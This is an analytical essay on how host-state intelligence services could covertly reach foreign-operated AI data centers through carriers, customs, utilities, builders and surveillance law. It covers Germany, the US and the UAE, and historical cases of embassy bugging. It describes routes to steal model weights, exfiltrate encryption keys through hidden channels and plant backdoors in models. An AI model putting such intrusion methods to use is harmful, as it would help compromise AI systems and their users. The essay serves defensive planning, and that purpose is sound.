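# Home-field advantages of host-state intelligence services over foreign-operated data centers

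## The host state's position around a foreign-operated data center

A data center is a building or campus full of servers, with the power, cooling and network links that keep them running. Data centers are often run by foreign companies. The country where the site stands is the host state, and the foreign company that runs the site and answers for its security is the operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiles public records of 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. US companies ran 18 percent of these projects by number, 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because the operators of just over half of the projects could not be identified.

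Intelligence services have targeted foreign telecommunications and data infrastructure for decades. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), AI changes how much value sits in a single facility and how quickly its loss could become a strategic disadvantage. Much of that value lies in the model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

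The host state's intelligence service avoids several of the obstacles that a hacker on another continent faces. The hacker starts with the site's internet-facing machines and whatever staff he can reach by email, and he has to get in, stay in, and carry data out past the operator's monitoring. The people who dig the trenches, inspect the crates and service the substation already have a lawful reason to be there, and they answer to the host government or need its licenses. If the operator suspects a break-in, the police who investigate it work for the same government.

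Each way in which the service could reach the site is a route. A host state holds at least these by default:

- Telecom carriers own the fiber under the street and the landing stations where undersea cables come ashore, and they work under licenses that the state grants.
- The national domain registry and the local internet providers steer users to the site's address, or could steer them to some other machine.
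- Customs officers can hold and open any crate of servers, and the operator usually sees only a delay.
- Electricity and water utilities run lines into the grounds, send crews to service them, and can read the site's consumption.
- Builders and their subcontractors pour the floors and lay the conduits, often before the operator has a guard of its own on the land.
- Guards usually come from a local firm, and they know when the building is quiet.
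- Police can arrive with a warrant, close a road, or question an employee whose residence permit the same government issues.
- Fire crews and safety inspectors have a right of entry, and a fire alarm empties the building just before the crew walks in.

Almost none of the people who work at a foreign-operated data center are spies, but for as long as the site stands, the host state's intelligence service can ask one of them for a favor, place its own officer there in a worker's uniform, or order a company to cooperate. Shared buildings increase the risk. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes "colocation" sites, where several companies lease racks under one roof and short-term local contractors constantly swap servers. The paper's main concern is Chinese tenants next to American ones, but a host service could just as easily rent a rack through a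 front company.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard reference on AI theft, largely sets aside theft by a host state. It lists 38 ways to steal a model and gives experts' judgments of how feasible each is for different attackers, but most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working by stealth. It warns that companies based in countries whose intelligence services use state power for operations on their own soil will have a "significantly harder time" than the analysis implies. That warning concerns a company's home country, but the same reasoning applies to a site it runs abroad. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, drew the same conclusion about building overseas when he spoke to Transformer, an AI news publication. Another RAND researcher added that the US government has less intelligence reach abroad to investigate or prevent a theft.

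It is difficult to estimate how much harder a data center is to defend against its host state. RAND's experts largely agreed about hacking in the narrow sense, but their answers diverged widely on wiretaps and side channels, physical entry, supply chains and human sources, which are the areas where a host state is strongest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though leading models have leaked. But many of RAND's national security interviewees mentioned that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

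### Covert access, legal demands and seizure

A host state can also seek access to a data center openly, through a legal demand, since local law may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. The operator then knows what the state wants and can contest the order or leave. It may also face a conflicting order from its home government. As Richardson and colleagues explain, international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory, so two governments can both have claims over the same data center. Neither claim guarantees control, which depends on enforcement power and whether the company cooperates.

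The host state can also seize the site. RAND's list includes armed break-in and military takeover, and commercial locks will not stop an army. But the operator learns of a seizure at once and can revoke the site's credentials, erase keys remotely and warn its customers.

The subject here is covert access, meaning access that the operator does not know about. An unaware operator keeps loading new models onto the same machines, and the intelligence service can come back for each one. A demand differs in that the operator knows about it. A secret order requiring a phone company to tap the site's line is covert even if it is legal in the host state, as is an order to a local employee that forbids her to tell headquarters.

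A treaty can remove only some of the host state's advantages over a foreign operator. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", under which foreign governments and firms would keep their data under their own national law wherever the servers are. Such an agreement could prevent many legal demands, but it would not change who controls the cables, customs inspections and the guard post.

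### What a service could take or alter

Weights are the main target because a file holds the product of enormously expensive training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a little less than a word). A thief with the weights also needs computing power and knowledge of the architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

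*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief with the chips, data and engineers can use a stolen training method to improve every model they train afterwards, although the method alone does not give them a working model. Some of these secrets are small enough to pass on in a short conversation or read off a screen, so a microphone in a meeting room, which is nearly useless for stealing a trillion-byte file, becomes a serious threat.

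User data matters at any site that serves customers, because their questions and documents pass through its servers. Even a host state with no laboratory able to exploit stolen model weights may care a great deal about what its residents, or foreign diplomats, type into a chatbot.

An intelligence service that has already copied an encrypted disk needs only the encryption key to read it. A common type of key is 32 bytes long, so copying it out of the data center will not trigger an alarm for unusually large transfers.

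The last asset is the integrity of the system, meaning that the model and the software around it are what the operator thinks they are. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's inputs among the assets to protect because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger sets off. An intelligence service with write access to the servers could, for instance, change how a model answers questions about the host's politics, and safeguards against copying would not detect the change.

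### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Data may need this protection at rest (on a disk), in transit (moving through a cable), and in use (while a processor computes on it).

Encryption methods for data at rest and in transit are mature because a disk or cable doesn't need to process the data it holds or carries. The sender encrypts the data first, and the key stays elsewhere. Someone who pulls a disk from a rack gets only encrypted data, while someone who taps the fiber also learns something about when, where and how much the site sends.

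Encryption does not ordinarily protect a model's weights while a server is using them. To produce an answer, a chip multiplies numbers that represent the user's words by the weights, and ordinary circuits can multiply only readable numbers. A readable copy of the weights must therefore exist somewhere inside the server for as long as it works. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are much slower. Encrypting the disk does not solve the problem, because the server must obtain the disk's key to load the weights, so an intruder who controls the running server does not need to break the disk's encryption.

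The industry's main answer, confidential computing, keeps the readable copy of the data inside a protected area of the processor, but Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for it exclude physical attacks. That exclusion is a problem for an operator on foreign soil. A technology described as mature has also not necessarily been proven against the strongest states. Their draft leaves open whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance link against those states, even with several validated encryption devices in a row.

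### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | Rough scale of one operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
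| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Criminal groups; also company insiders | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
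| OC4 | 100 people with mixed skills, a year, up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard state operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations |

RAND says that systems at security levels SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for, but that an SL5 system can only plausibly be claimed to do so. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most, which use expertise years ahead of anything public and infrastructure that took decades to build.

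RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5 include legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure. A mid-level service may lack both when its target is overseas, but it has them at home. RAND also notes that cost estimates can be misleading for states, because a service that has already built its tools pays only the small extra cost of using them again. A host state has likewise already paid for its wiretap rooms and customs warehouses. It seems reasonable to infer that a host service with an OC4 budget can do things at its own border that would take a much larger operation elsewhere, though nobody has published an estimate of how much larger.

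SL5 is still a target. Version 0.1 of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, from a task force that includes security staff from AI laboratories, aims to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It focuses on what they must plan years ahead, such as building the facility.

### Overseas AI sites in late 2026

Companies build data centers abroad for power, speed and money. In parts of the United States, a grid connection takes years and local opposition to data centers is growing, while Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment from sovereign wealth funds. Brookings adds that systems that answer users in real time work better near those users, whereas training can happen almost anywhere.

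The largest plans date from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi as the start of a 5-gigawatt campus, with the Emirati company G42 leading a consortium of US partners. Saudi Arabia made its own agreements through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. According to CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, the US aims in the partnerships included tying Gulf infrastructure to American rather than Chinese technology and drawing Gulf capital into US AI development.

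Delivery lagged behind the announcements. The Commerce Department did not approve 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for G42 and Humain, enough for about 100 megawatts per country, until November 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The approvals carried security and reporting conditions. On July 14, 2026, the department moved the UAE into the export category of close US allies, which removed both the license requirement and the conditions. Just Security argues that weights in the Gulf may now be harder to protect because Washington has less visibility and legal authority there. A January 2025 US rule had restricted where companies could store weights and with what safeguards, but Shah and Feldman call it effectively dead.

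Construction continues despite the war with Iran. Stargate UAE, the campus's $30 billion first phase, was due to bring its first 200 megawatts online in 2026. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that after Iranian strikes on data centers in the region, officials began to revise the rest of the plan into a network of dispersed sites. The same Reuters story reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, the company leading construction. This gives the state a short route into the campus through its builder, though it is not evidence of spying, and the UAE would risk a great deal if an operator caught it.

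New business was still arriving in the autumn. In October, Humain added 84 megawatts to its Nvidia deal, including 50 for an American customer not named in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon's Saudi cloud region was due to open before the end of the year. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Demand is less certain than these deals suggest. In *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, Hancock (2026) thought that Humain could struggle to secure customers even as it prepared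 to sell shares to the public.

### An example site and three ratings

Suppose a foreign company runs a site with 10,000 servers in a host state, and the site holds a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte. Both numbers are realistic. RAND put the largest models of 2024 in the terabyte range. An AI server with eight chips draws more than 10 kilowatts at full load, so the site would need well over 100 megawatts, roughly the scale of Stargate UAE's first stage.

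Eight current chips together have enough memory for the whole terabyte, so each of the 10,000 servers might hold a complete copy, and a thief needs only one. However, the size of a copy helps the defender by slowing its removal. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, but about three months through a hidden channel of 1 megabit per second, which gives the defender more time to notice. The key to an encrypted copy is much smaller and would pass through the same hidden channel in less than a thousandth of a second.

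Once the operator's safeguards are in place, each route into such a site is rated closed if they stop it, narrowed if they make it harder for the service to use or easier for the operator to detect, and open if they leave it largely unchanged. A rating only makes sense for a particular asset. For example, good encryption on a cable may keep the weights from the carrier completely, but the carrier can still see how much traffic the site sends and when.

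## Judging what a host state's services may and can do

Before an operator signs for land, it has to work out what the host's services could do to the site. It should assess each route the services could use separately, filling in the same six entries for each, because a single grade for the whole country would hide differences between them. A government may own the telephone company but have no stake in the electricity grid, or regulate wiretaps closely and customs inspections hardly at all.

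| Entry | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can the service use this route, or order someone else to, without breaking its own country's law? | Statutes, bills and the official notes that explain them |
| Technical capability | Does it have the tools and staff, or a partner or contractor who does? | Past cases, court files, accounts by former staff |
| Ownership of the chokepoint | Who owns and runs the cable, warehouse or substation? | Company registers, licenses, shareholder lists |
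| Independent oversight | Must anyone outside the service approve the act or review it afterwards? | The oversight body's mandate and reports |
| Secrecy duties | Could a supplier lawfully warn the operator? | Telecom and intelligence law |
| Motive | What would the service want here, and for whom might it collect? | National AI plans, alliances, trade disputes |

The entries should not be added into a score, because each affects the judgment differently. Capability and ownership determine whether the service can use a route at all. Legal power matters mostly because it lets the service compel others to help. A carrier can refuse a request for a favor, but it will usually obey an order backed by fines. Oversight and secrecy duties affect how likely the operator is to find out. Motive goes last because it changes fastest, and a data center may outlast several governments. The operator should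 date every entry, and where it cannot fill one in, it should write "unknown" and plan as if the answer were unfavorable.

### Germany

After several changes to the draft in 2026, the Bundestag, Germany's elected chamber of parliament, passed a reform of the country's intelligence law on November 13. It overhauls the rules for the two main civilian services, the BND, which works on foreign intelligence, and the BfV, which works on domestic threats. The roll-call vote on the *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) was 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) quotes Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, who called it the largest revision of intelligence law in the country's history. According to *BND und Verfassungsschutz* (Rath, 2026), the BND will now act as well as gather information, for example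 by disabling the computers of state hackers who attack Germany.

The Federal Council, which represents the state governments, has yet to take its final decision. Its first-round opinion, which the government had forwarded to parliament by October 1, asked for changes, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026). Freshfields' *Data on demand* (2026), an August law firm briefing, gives December 18 as the last date on which the Council can decide. The Constitutional Court's December 31 deadline for lawful oversight rules adds pressure to finish. Until the Council has decided and the law has appeared in the official gazette, an operator should list the new powers as "passed by the Bundestag" and record the date of entry into force separately.

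The storage power concerns traffic that the BND copies from telecom networks. Under the old rules, according to heise online's *BND should be allowed to hack IT giants and monitor internet nodes*, the service could keep metadata (who communicated with whom, and when) for a limited time, but had to filter content live against a list of search terms. A draft that leaked in January would have let it store up to 30 percent of all traffic, including content, for six months and search it later. The bill that the cabinet sent to parliament in August would still let the BND store content and search it later. The limits are six months for content and twelve months for communications data such as IP addresses and connection times, according to the German Federal Government's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed*.

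A ministerial draft from July had meanwhile cut the volume limit to 15 percent. Schantz (2026), a lawyer and former senior ministry official, reviewed the draft at the request of a civil-liberties group in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*. He concluded that the lower limit would have almost no effect, because it is a share of network capacity, not of actual traffic. Even Germany's largest internet exchange normally uses no more than about 15 percent of its capacity. If an exchange can carry 100 terabits per second and actually carries 15, the limit permits the BND to copy everything. The Bundestag amended the bill before passing it, so the storage periods and the limit both need checking against the published law.

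The information about covert entry is firmer for the version that passed. BfV officers may secretly enter homes under certain conditions, for instance to read data from a device on the spot. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that the legal hurdles are very high and that every entry needs advance approval. The BND gets its own entry power inside Germany. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, report that the governing parties added an advance check to this power a few days before the vote, but expect the check to achieve little.

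Whether this power covers a data center depends on the meaning of *Wohnung*, the word both accounts use. In ordinary German it means a dwelling, but since 1971 the Constitutional Court has read the Basic Law's protection of the *Wohnung* against entry to include business premises. Some state police laws define the word in the same way. If the new statutes follow that usage, a service could secretly enter an office or a server hall, subject to the same advance approval as for an apartment. If they mean only dwellings, covert entry to a server hall would need some other legal basis. The wider reading seems more likely, but a German lawyer should confirm it from the statute's own definitions. On either reading, the service could enter the apartment of an engineer who takes a work laptop home.

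Suppliers will notice the reform's secrecy duties most. Under the cabinet's bill, as Freshfields describes it, the services can demand data from carmakers, online platforms and payment firms, with stricter conditions for cloud providers. A company that receives such a demand may not tell its customers or anyone else, even where another law would oblige it to report, and disclosure is a criminal offense. A contract clause that requires a German supplier to disclose government requests therefore gives little protection wherever the duty applies. The bill places no general obligation on companies to decrypt data or build in backdoors, an omission welcomed by Bitkom, the German digital industry association. A supplier that never held the operator's keys would have only encrypted data to hand over.

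According to Schantz, the July draft would also let the BND secretly hack into telecom providers inside Germany if a foreign company controls them, as with Vodafone or O2. The drafters presumed that a foreign parent would tell its subsidiary not to cooperate. Under another provision, the BND could break into the systems of hosting and cloud companies that have suffered a cyberattack and copy parts of them if asking the provider would spoil the investigation. Schantz objected that neither power came with adequate approval in advance. These provisions matter more to a foreign AI company than the home-entry power that dominated the news, and an operator should look for them first in the final text.

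According to his review, the draft would also have obliged the BSI, Germany's civilian cybersecurity agency, to pass newly reported software flaws to the BND without waiting for a request, so that the BND could use them before the manufacturer fixed them. An operator that reported a flaw in its own servers to the BSI would in effect be informing the BND. He also notes that the Independent Oversight Council, which the government presents as a court-like body that must approve the most intrusive measures beforehand, would oversee only the processing of personal data and have no general power to review legality. Model weights are not obviously personal data, so copying them might escape the Council's review, though this inference from the July wording is untested.

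Private companies run most German networks, and the federal government and its development bank together hold over a quarter of Deutsche Telekom. The BND would usually have to compel a carrier or break into it, so more people would know about the operation. The evidence on motive is mixed. The July draft banned economic espionage in its rules on bulk interception, which Schantz considered an improvement, but it also named AI among the "disruptive technologies" that can justify the BND's interest. The BND might seek the same file to learn whether a foreign model threatens Germany or to help German industry.

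### United States

Foreign companies also run data centers in the United States, where the relevant law changed in 2024. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. A special court approves the program's general rules for up to a year at a time, but does not approve individual targets. The government can give orders, called directives, only to an "electronic communication service provider". For years the term covered phone companies, email and cloud services, and other communications firms with access to their customers' messages.

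In 2022 the court ruled that one company did not fit the definition, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The New York Times later reported that the company was a data center for cloud computing. Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or might do so. It exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities. Critics in the Senate warned that the new wording could cover landlords, cleaners and security guards.

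For a foreign-operated site, this shifts the pressure from the operator to its suppliers. The building's landlord, or a maintenance firm whose technicians can touch the racks, could receive a directive. The recipient must keep the collection secret. It can challenge the directive only before the same special court, and the operator might never hear of the case.

Section 702 covers foreign targets abroad and their communications, so it fits a chatbot's user data much better than model weights. Another part of the same statute is better suited to obtaining the weights, because it allows secret physical searches of premises that a foreign power or its agent uses, normally with an order from the special court. A company that a foreign government directs and controls counts as a foreign power. If the government openly acknowledges that control, the attorney general can in some circumstances approve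 the search without a court order. A state-owned operator is therefore more exposed in Virginia than a private one with the same servers.

The 2024 act extended Section 702 only until April 2026, so the definition came back before Congress in that year's renewal debate. The operator should therefore base its legal entry for the United States on the text in force on the day of the decision, after checking whether the 2024 wording still applies. Even if Section 702 had lapsed, collection could have continued under existing directives until the court's approval expired.

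In the United States, private carriers own the networks. The country's technical capability is among the greatest in the world, and the National Security Agency would fall in RAND's top attacker class, OC5. Oversight is real but has weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that had published detailed reviews of Section 702, lost its quorum in January 2025 when the president removed three of its members.

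### United Arab Emirates

In the UAE, ownership is the clearest of the six entries. The Emirates Investment Authority, a federal sovereign wealth fund, holds 60 percent of e&, the carrier formerly called Etisalat, and state-linked investors hold most of du, the other national carrier. The state also appoints the regulator that licenses both. An intelligence service that wants access to the line into the campus therefore does not have to hack a carrier or take it to court. The state has similar control over G42, the campus's builder.

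In July 2009, for example, Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers a message urging them to install a software update, which it described as a fix for network performance. Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry, said that it had not authorized the update and that the software could give outsiders access to private information on the phones. Customers discovered the problem largely because the software drained their batteries, so they might not have noticed a better-made version.

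The state has also bought capability from abroad. In January 2019 Reuters described Project Raven, in which former US intelligence staff helped an Emirati agency hack the phones of activists, diplomats and foreign leaders. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay more than $1.6 million in a settlement with the US Justice Department. The size of a country or its universities can be a misleading guide to its technical capability, because it can hire experienced people from other countries.

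An operator can complete little of the legal entry from public sources. The UAE's 2021 data protection law exempts government data and the personal data that security authorities hold. The Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, is advisory, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members. No independent court or commission publishes reviews of what the services intercept. The operator should therefore write "none known" under oversight. It should also list a supplier's freedom to warn it as doubtful, whatever the contract says.

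The UAE has motives both for and against theft. It has staked a large part of its economic plans on being a trusted place to run American AI, and a proven theft would badly damage that trust. But its own laboratories train language models, so unlike many host states it could use stolen weights or training methods.

### Why the law on paper is a weak guide to conduct

Ranking these three hosts by the covert powers in their published laws would mostly measure how openly each country legislates. Germany would look the most dangerous. Its cabinet's bill ran to more than 730 pages, and lawyers, industry groups and opposition parties scrutinized it in public. The UAE has published far less, so there is less to object to.

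A service may do more than written law authorizes. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without the court orders that the surveillance statute required. The public learned of it only in December 2005, from The New York Times, even though the United States had an intelligence court and two congressional oversight committees. In a milder example, Schantz notes that Germany's BND routinely buys personal data from commercial brokers, mostly data collected for advertising, although no statute regulates the practice. The law also binds only the host's own services, not a third state's officers who work on the host's territory with its quiet consent.

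The law does not set a lower bound on what a service does either, because a service may use much less power than it has. In 2024 the US Justice Department promised senators that it would apply the widened provider definition only to the type of company at issue in the court case. If the department kept its word, almost none of the landlords and cleaners critics worried about ever received a directive. Later administrations can drop that promise, however. Money and staff also limit what services do. According to beck-aktuell, Germany prevented many planned terrorist attacks in recent years only because foreign services supplied the decisive tip, partly because its own services lacked legal powers. New powers alone will not supply the missing engineers and linguists.

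The statutes show fairly reliably whom the state can compel and whether that person may talk about it. They also show what the services have asked for, which hints at the methods they expect to use. A service's actions at a given site depend more on what it stands to gain and lose than on the statutes.

### Would a host that wants the investment spy on it?

A government that courts a foreign data center has good reason not to spy on it. Getting caught would scare off other investors and might lose the host its supply of advanced chips. Many people who defend building in the Gulf make this argument, and it is persuasive. This incentive may partly explain why there is no confirmed case of a host state's intelligence service stealing from such a data center.

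A host should expect to lose by spying when *p* × *L* is greater than *V*, where *V* is what the stolen asset is worth to the host, *L* is what the host loses if the operator catches it, and *p* is the chance of being caught. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to the host and exposure would cost it the whole $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. A chance of detection above about 3 percent would then deter it. But the host may lose less than that, because buildings and substations cannot leave the country and an operator that has paid for them will hesitate to walk away. If exposure would cost the host only $3 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed 33 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but whether the threat of exposure deters the host depends on numbers that neither side knows well.

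The chance of being caught depends heavily on the route. A stranger who opens a server in a guarded hall may be recorded by a camera, break a seal or be noticed by a technician. A state-owned carrier that copies traffic inside its own building is very unlikely to be caught, so even a large investment at stake will not deter the service. Good relations therefore give the operator some protection against easily detected operations but very little against others. The intelligence service may also act without first asking the ministry that negotiated the deal, since the service gets the information while the ministry bears most of the loss if the operation is exposed.

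A data center can become a more valuable target after the contract is signed. A site built to run an older model for customers may later hold the newest one, or its training code. A host that would not have risked the relationship to steal the older model might reconsider, especially if its own laboratories have fallen behind. War or a diplomatic break would change the host's calculation even faster, since it may expect to lose the investment anyway.

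Foreign leverage works only if someone is able and willing to punish the host. Washington can threaten the UAE's access to American chips, though it gave up some of that leverage in July 2026 when it dropped the license requirement. A European or Gulf company with a site in the United States cannot make a comparable threat. A victim that is raising money or preparing to sell shares also has reasons not to announce that it lost its most valuable asset, and a quiet complaint harms the host much less than a public scandal.

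A host may also collect for someone else. Schantz points out that the July draft would have let the BND pass unfiltered intercepted traffic to foreign services under cooperation agreements. Germany relies on tips from abroad, so it has a reason to want something to offer in return. The partner gets the material without facing the consequences if the investor finds out, so a host with little use for model weights may still have a partner that wants them. American officials worried for years about the Chinese ties of the UAE company G42, which said in 2024 that it had cut its ties to Chinese companies.

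A French case from the late 1980s tests the argument. According to press reports in 1990, France's foreign intelligence service had placed agents in the French offices of American technology companies, including IBM and Texas Instruments. Pierre Marion, who had led the service early in that decade, said publicly in 1991 that France and the United States were political allies but competitors in technology. France wanted the companies' investment throughout, and they stayed after the story came out. One old case cannot establish how often hosts behave this way, but it shows that wanting the investment was not enough to prevent the spying.

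In the record for each route, the operator should give weight to a friendly motive only where the service would run a real risk of discovery. The operator has little control over *V* or *L*, but it can raise *p*. Seals, cameras and inspections that reveal an intrusion can deter a host that values the relationship, even where they could not physically stop its officers.

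## Building and powering the site: contractors and utilities

An operator has the least control over a data center during construction. For a year or more, hundreds of people from other companies work on the site, and concrete, insulation and paint then cover whatever they leave behind. An intelligence service that hides a device in the structure runs little risk of discovery, so the host state's wish to keep the foreign investment does little to deter it.

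The host state learns about the site before construction begins, because planning and fire authorities generally require drawings of the rooms, exits, power supply and cable routes. Hiring an architect from the operator's home country does not change that, but it can make it easier to keep other details abroad. These include the positions of sensors and the choice of racks that will hold the weights, which would help an intruder most.

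*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that security features are harder and more expensive to add to a finished building than during design, and that some have to go in from the start. It also lists cables, cooling and power systems among the things an attacker could tamper with before installation.

### Moscow and Addis Ababa

The United States began building a new embassy in Moscow in 1979. Soviet workers put up the building, and Soviet plants cast many of its concrete parts off-site, where no American could watch. American security staff found listening devices in the building, and in August 1985 the United States sent the Soviet workers away. Further searches found so many devices inside the structural parts that in 1988 President Reagan recommended tearing the building down. After years of argument, cleared American crews instead replaced the top two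 floors with four secure ones. The embassy moved into the building in 2000.

The United States also used its position as a host. The New York Times reported in 2001 that American agencies had dug a tunnel under the new Soviet embassy in Washington.

The second precedent involves a builder from a third country. China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, which a Chinese state company built and which opened in January 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the organization's technical staff had noticed a year earlier that its servers were busiest between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were empty. It also reported that the servers had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years, and that a later search had found microphones in desks and walls.

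China's ambassador to the African Union called the report preposterous, and the chair of the African Union Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, said it was false. The African Union's denial is weak evidence, because it depended on Chinese support and had reason to avoid a quarrel. But nobody has published the technical evidence, and the case remains an allegation. If the report is right, nobody noticed anything in the building for five years, until someone looked at the network traffic and found the transfers.

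### What the American rules require

The United States has the most detailed public rules for building a room that resists this kind of spying. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), first published in 2010, covers sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, the rooms where US agencies handle their most closely held intelligence. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group, a January 2025 memorandum gave all SCIFs in the United States until the end of 2028 to comply. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details.

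Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard, published in March 2026, applies some of these rules to AI. Any system with network access to protected models or secrets must be inside a Red Zone, a hardened area built to the ICD 705 standards. Black Zones can be in the same building but have no network path to protected information.

**Enclosure.** The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. A typical American SCIF wall has three layers of wallboard and runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, so that nobody can climb over it above the ceiling tiles. If the wall must also resist a break-in, the builders add steel mesh or plywood. Vents larger than 96 square inches need bars and a hatch for inspecting them.

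**Utility entries.** Electricity should enter at a single point, and so should telecom cables as far as possible. Staff must account for the purpose of every cable and remove unused ones, or ground any metal ones that cannot be removed. Pipes and wires that serve the neighbors may not cross the room without special approval.

**Emissions.** Electronic equipment leaks information through the radio waves it gives off and small changes in the current it draws. TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against these leaks. The SL5 draft calls for metal shielding around the Red Zone and for power conditioning equipment, which keeps the activity inside from showing on the outside power line. Machines that work directly with the weights also need shielded racks. Commercial practice falls far short of this. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026)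 compared widely used standards and found that they rarely recommend adequate emission controls except for classified sites.

US rules for building a SCIF (a secure room for classified intelligence) abroad are meant to keep suppliers from knowing which goods will end up in it. In countries with a low or medium technical threat, cleared US citizens may pick up to 35 percent of the materials at random from the project's general stock. In higher-threat countries the limit is 25 percent, which may be exceeded only if staff can inspect each piece. Materials that staff cannot inspect may come from local shops, but the buyer must choose them without advance notice, must not mention the secure room, and should avoid returning to the same shop. All materials are then kept in a locked store under American control.

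Uncleared workers may lay the main utilities while construction surveillance technicians watch them. These technicians have security clearances and know both the building trades and how people hide devices. They must watch the points where pipes and cables cross the perimeter and be present when anyone fills in a trench. Only cleared Americans may do the finishing work, such as closing the walls, sealing the wallboard and painting.

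### What an operator can do when the builders are local

A private company can copy much of this, but it has no clearances to give and no embassy behind it.

| Requirement | Feasible with local builders? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous enclosure | Yes | Someone has to inspect each wall before it closes |
| Few, sealed utility entries | Yes | They must be in the first drawings |
| Shielding and conditioned power | Yes, with foreign specialists | Cost and cooling at the scale of a data hall |
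| Randomly chosen materials | Mostly | Concrete and large custom parts come to order |
| Watched construction | Partly | It takes many trained watchers with a right to be on site day and night |
| Cleared workers for finishing | No, but the operator's own staff can do it | The host issues their visas |
| Background checks on workers | Hardly | The host keeps the files |

The last row shows how the American rules fail when the host state is the suspect. When a SCIF project uses foreign workers, its security manager checks them against criminal and security files, including those of the host country's agencies, but a host service that has placed an officer among the workers will not report him. The Americans can also check the CIA's records, which a company cannot do.

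Companies also have less say over local conditions than the US military does. In *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the Department of Defense tells US military builders abroad to follow the strictest of its own rules and its agreements with the host government. A company often has no such agreement and has to accept the local building code and labor rules. Some operators rent a hall in a shared building and do not control all of it. The *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist*, a form from the Office of the US Director of National Intelligence, requires whoever fills it in to state whether the owner controls the entire building, including space that foreign nationals occupy.

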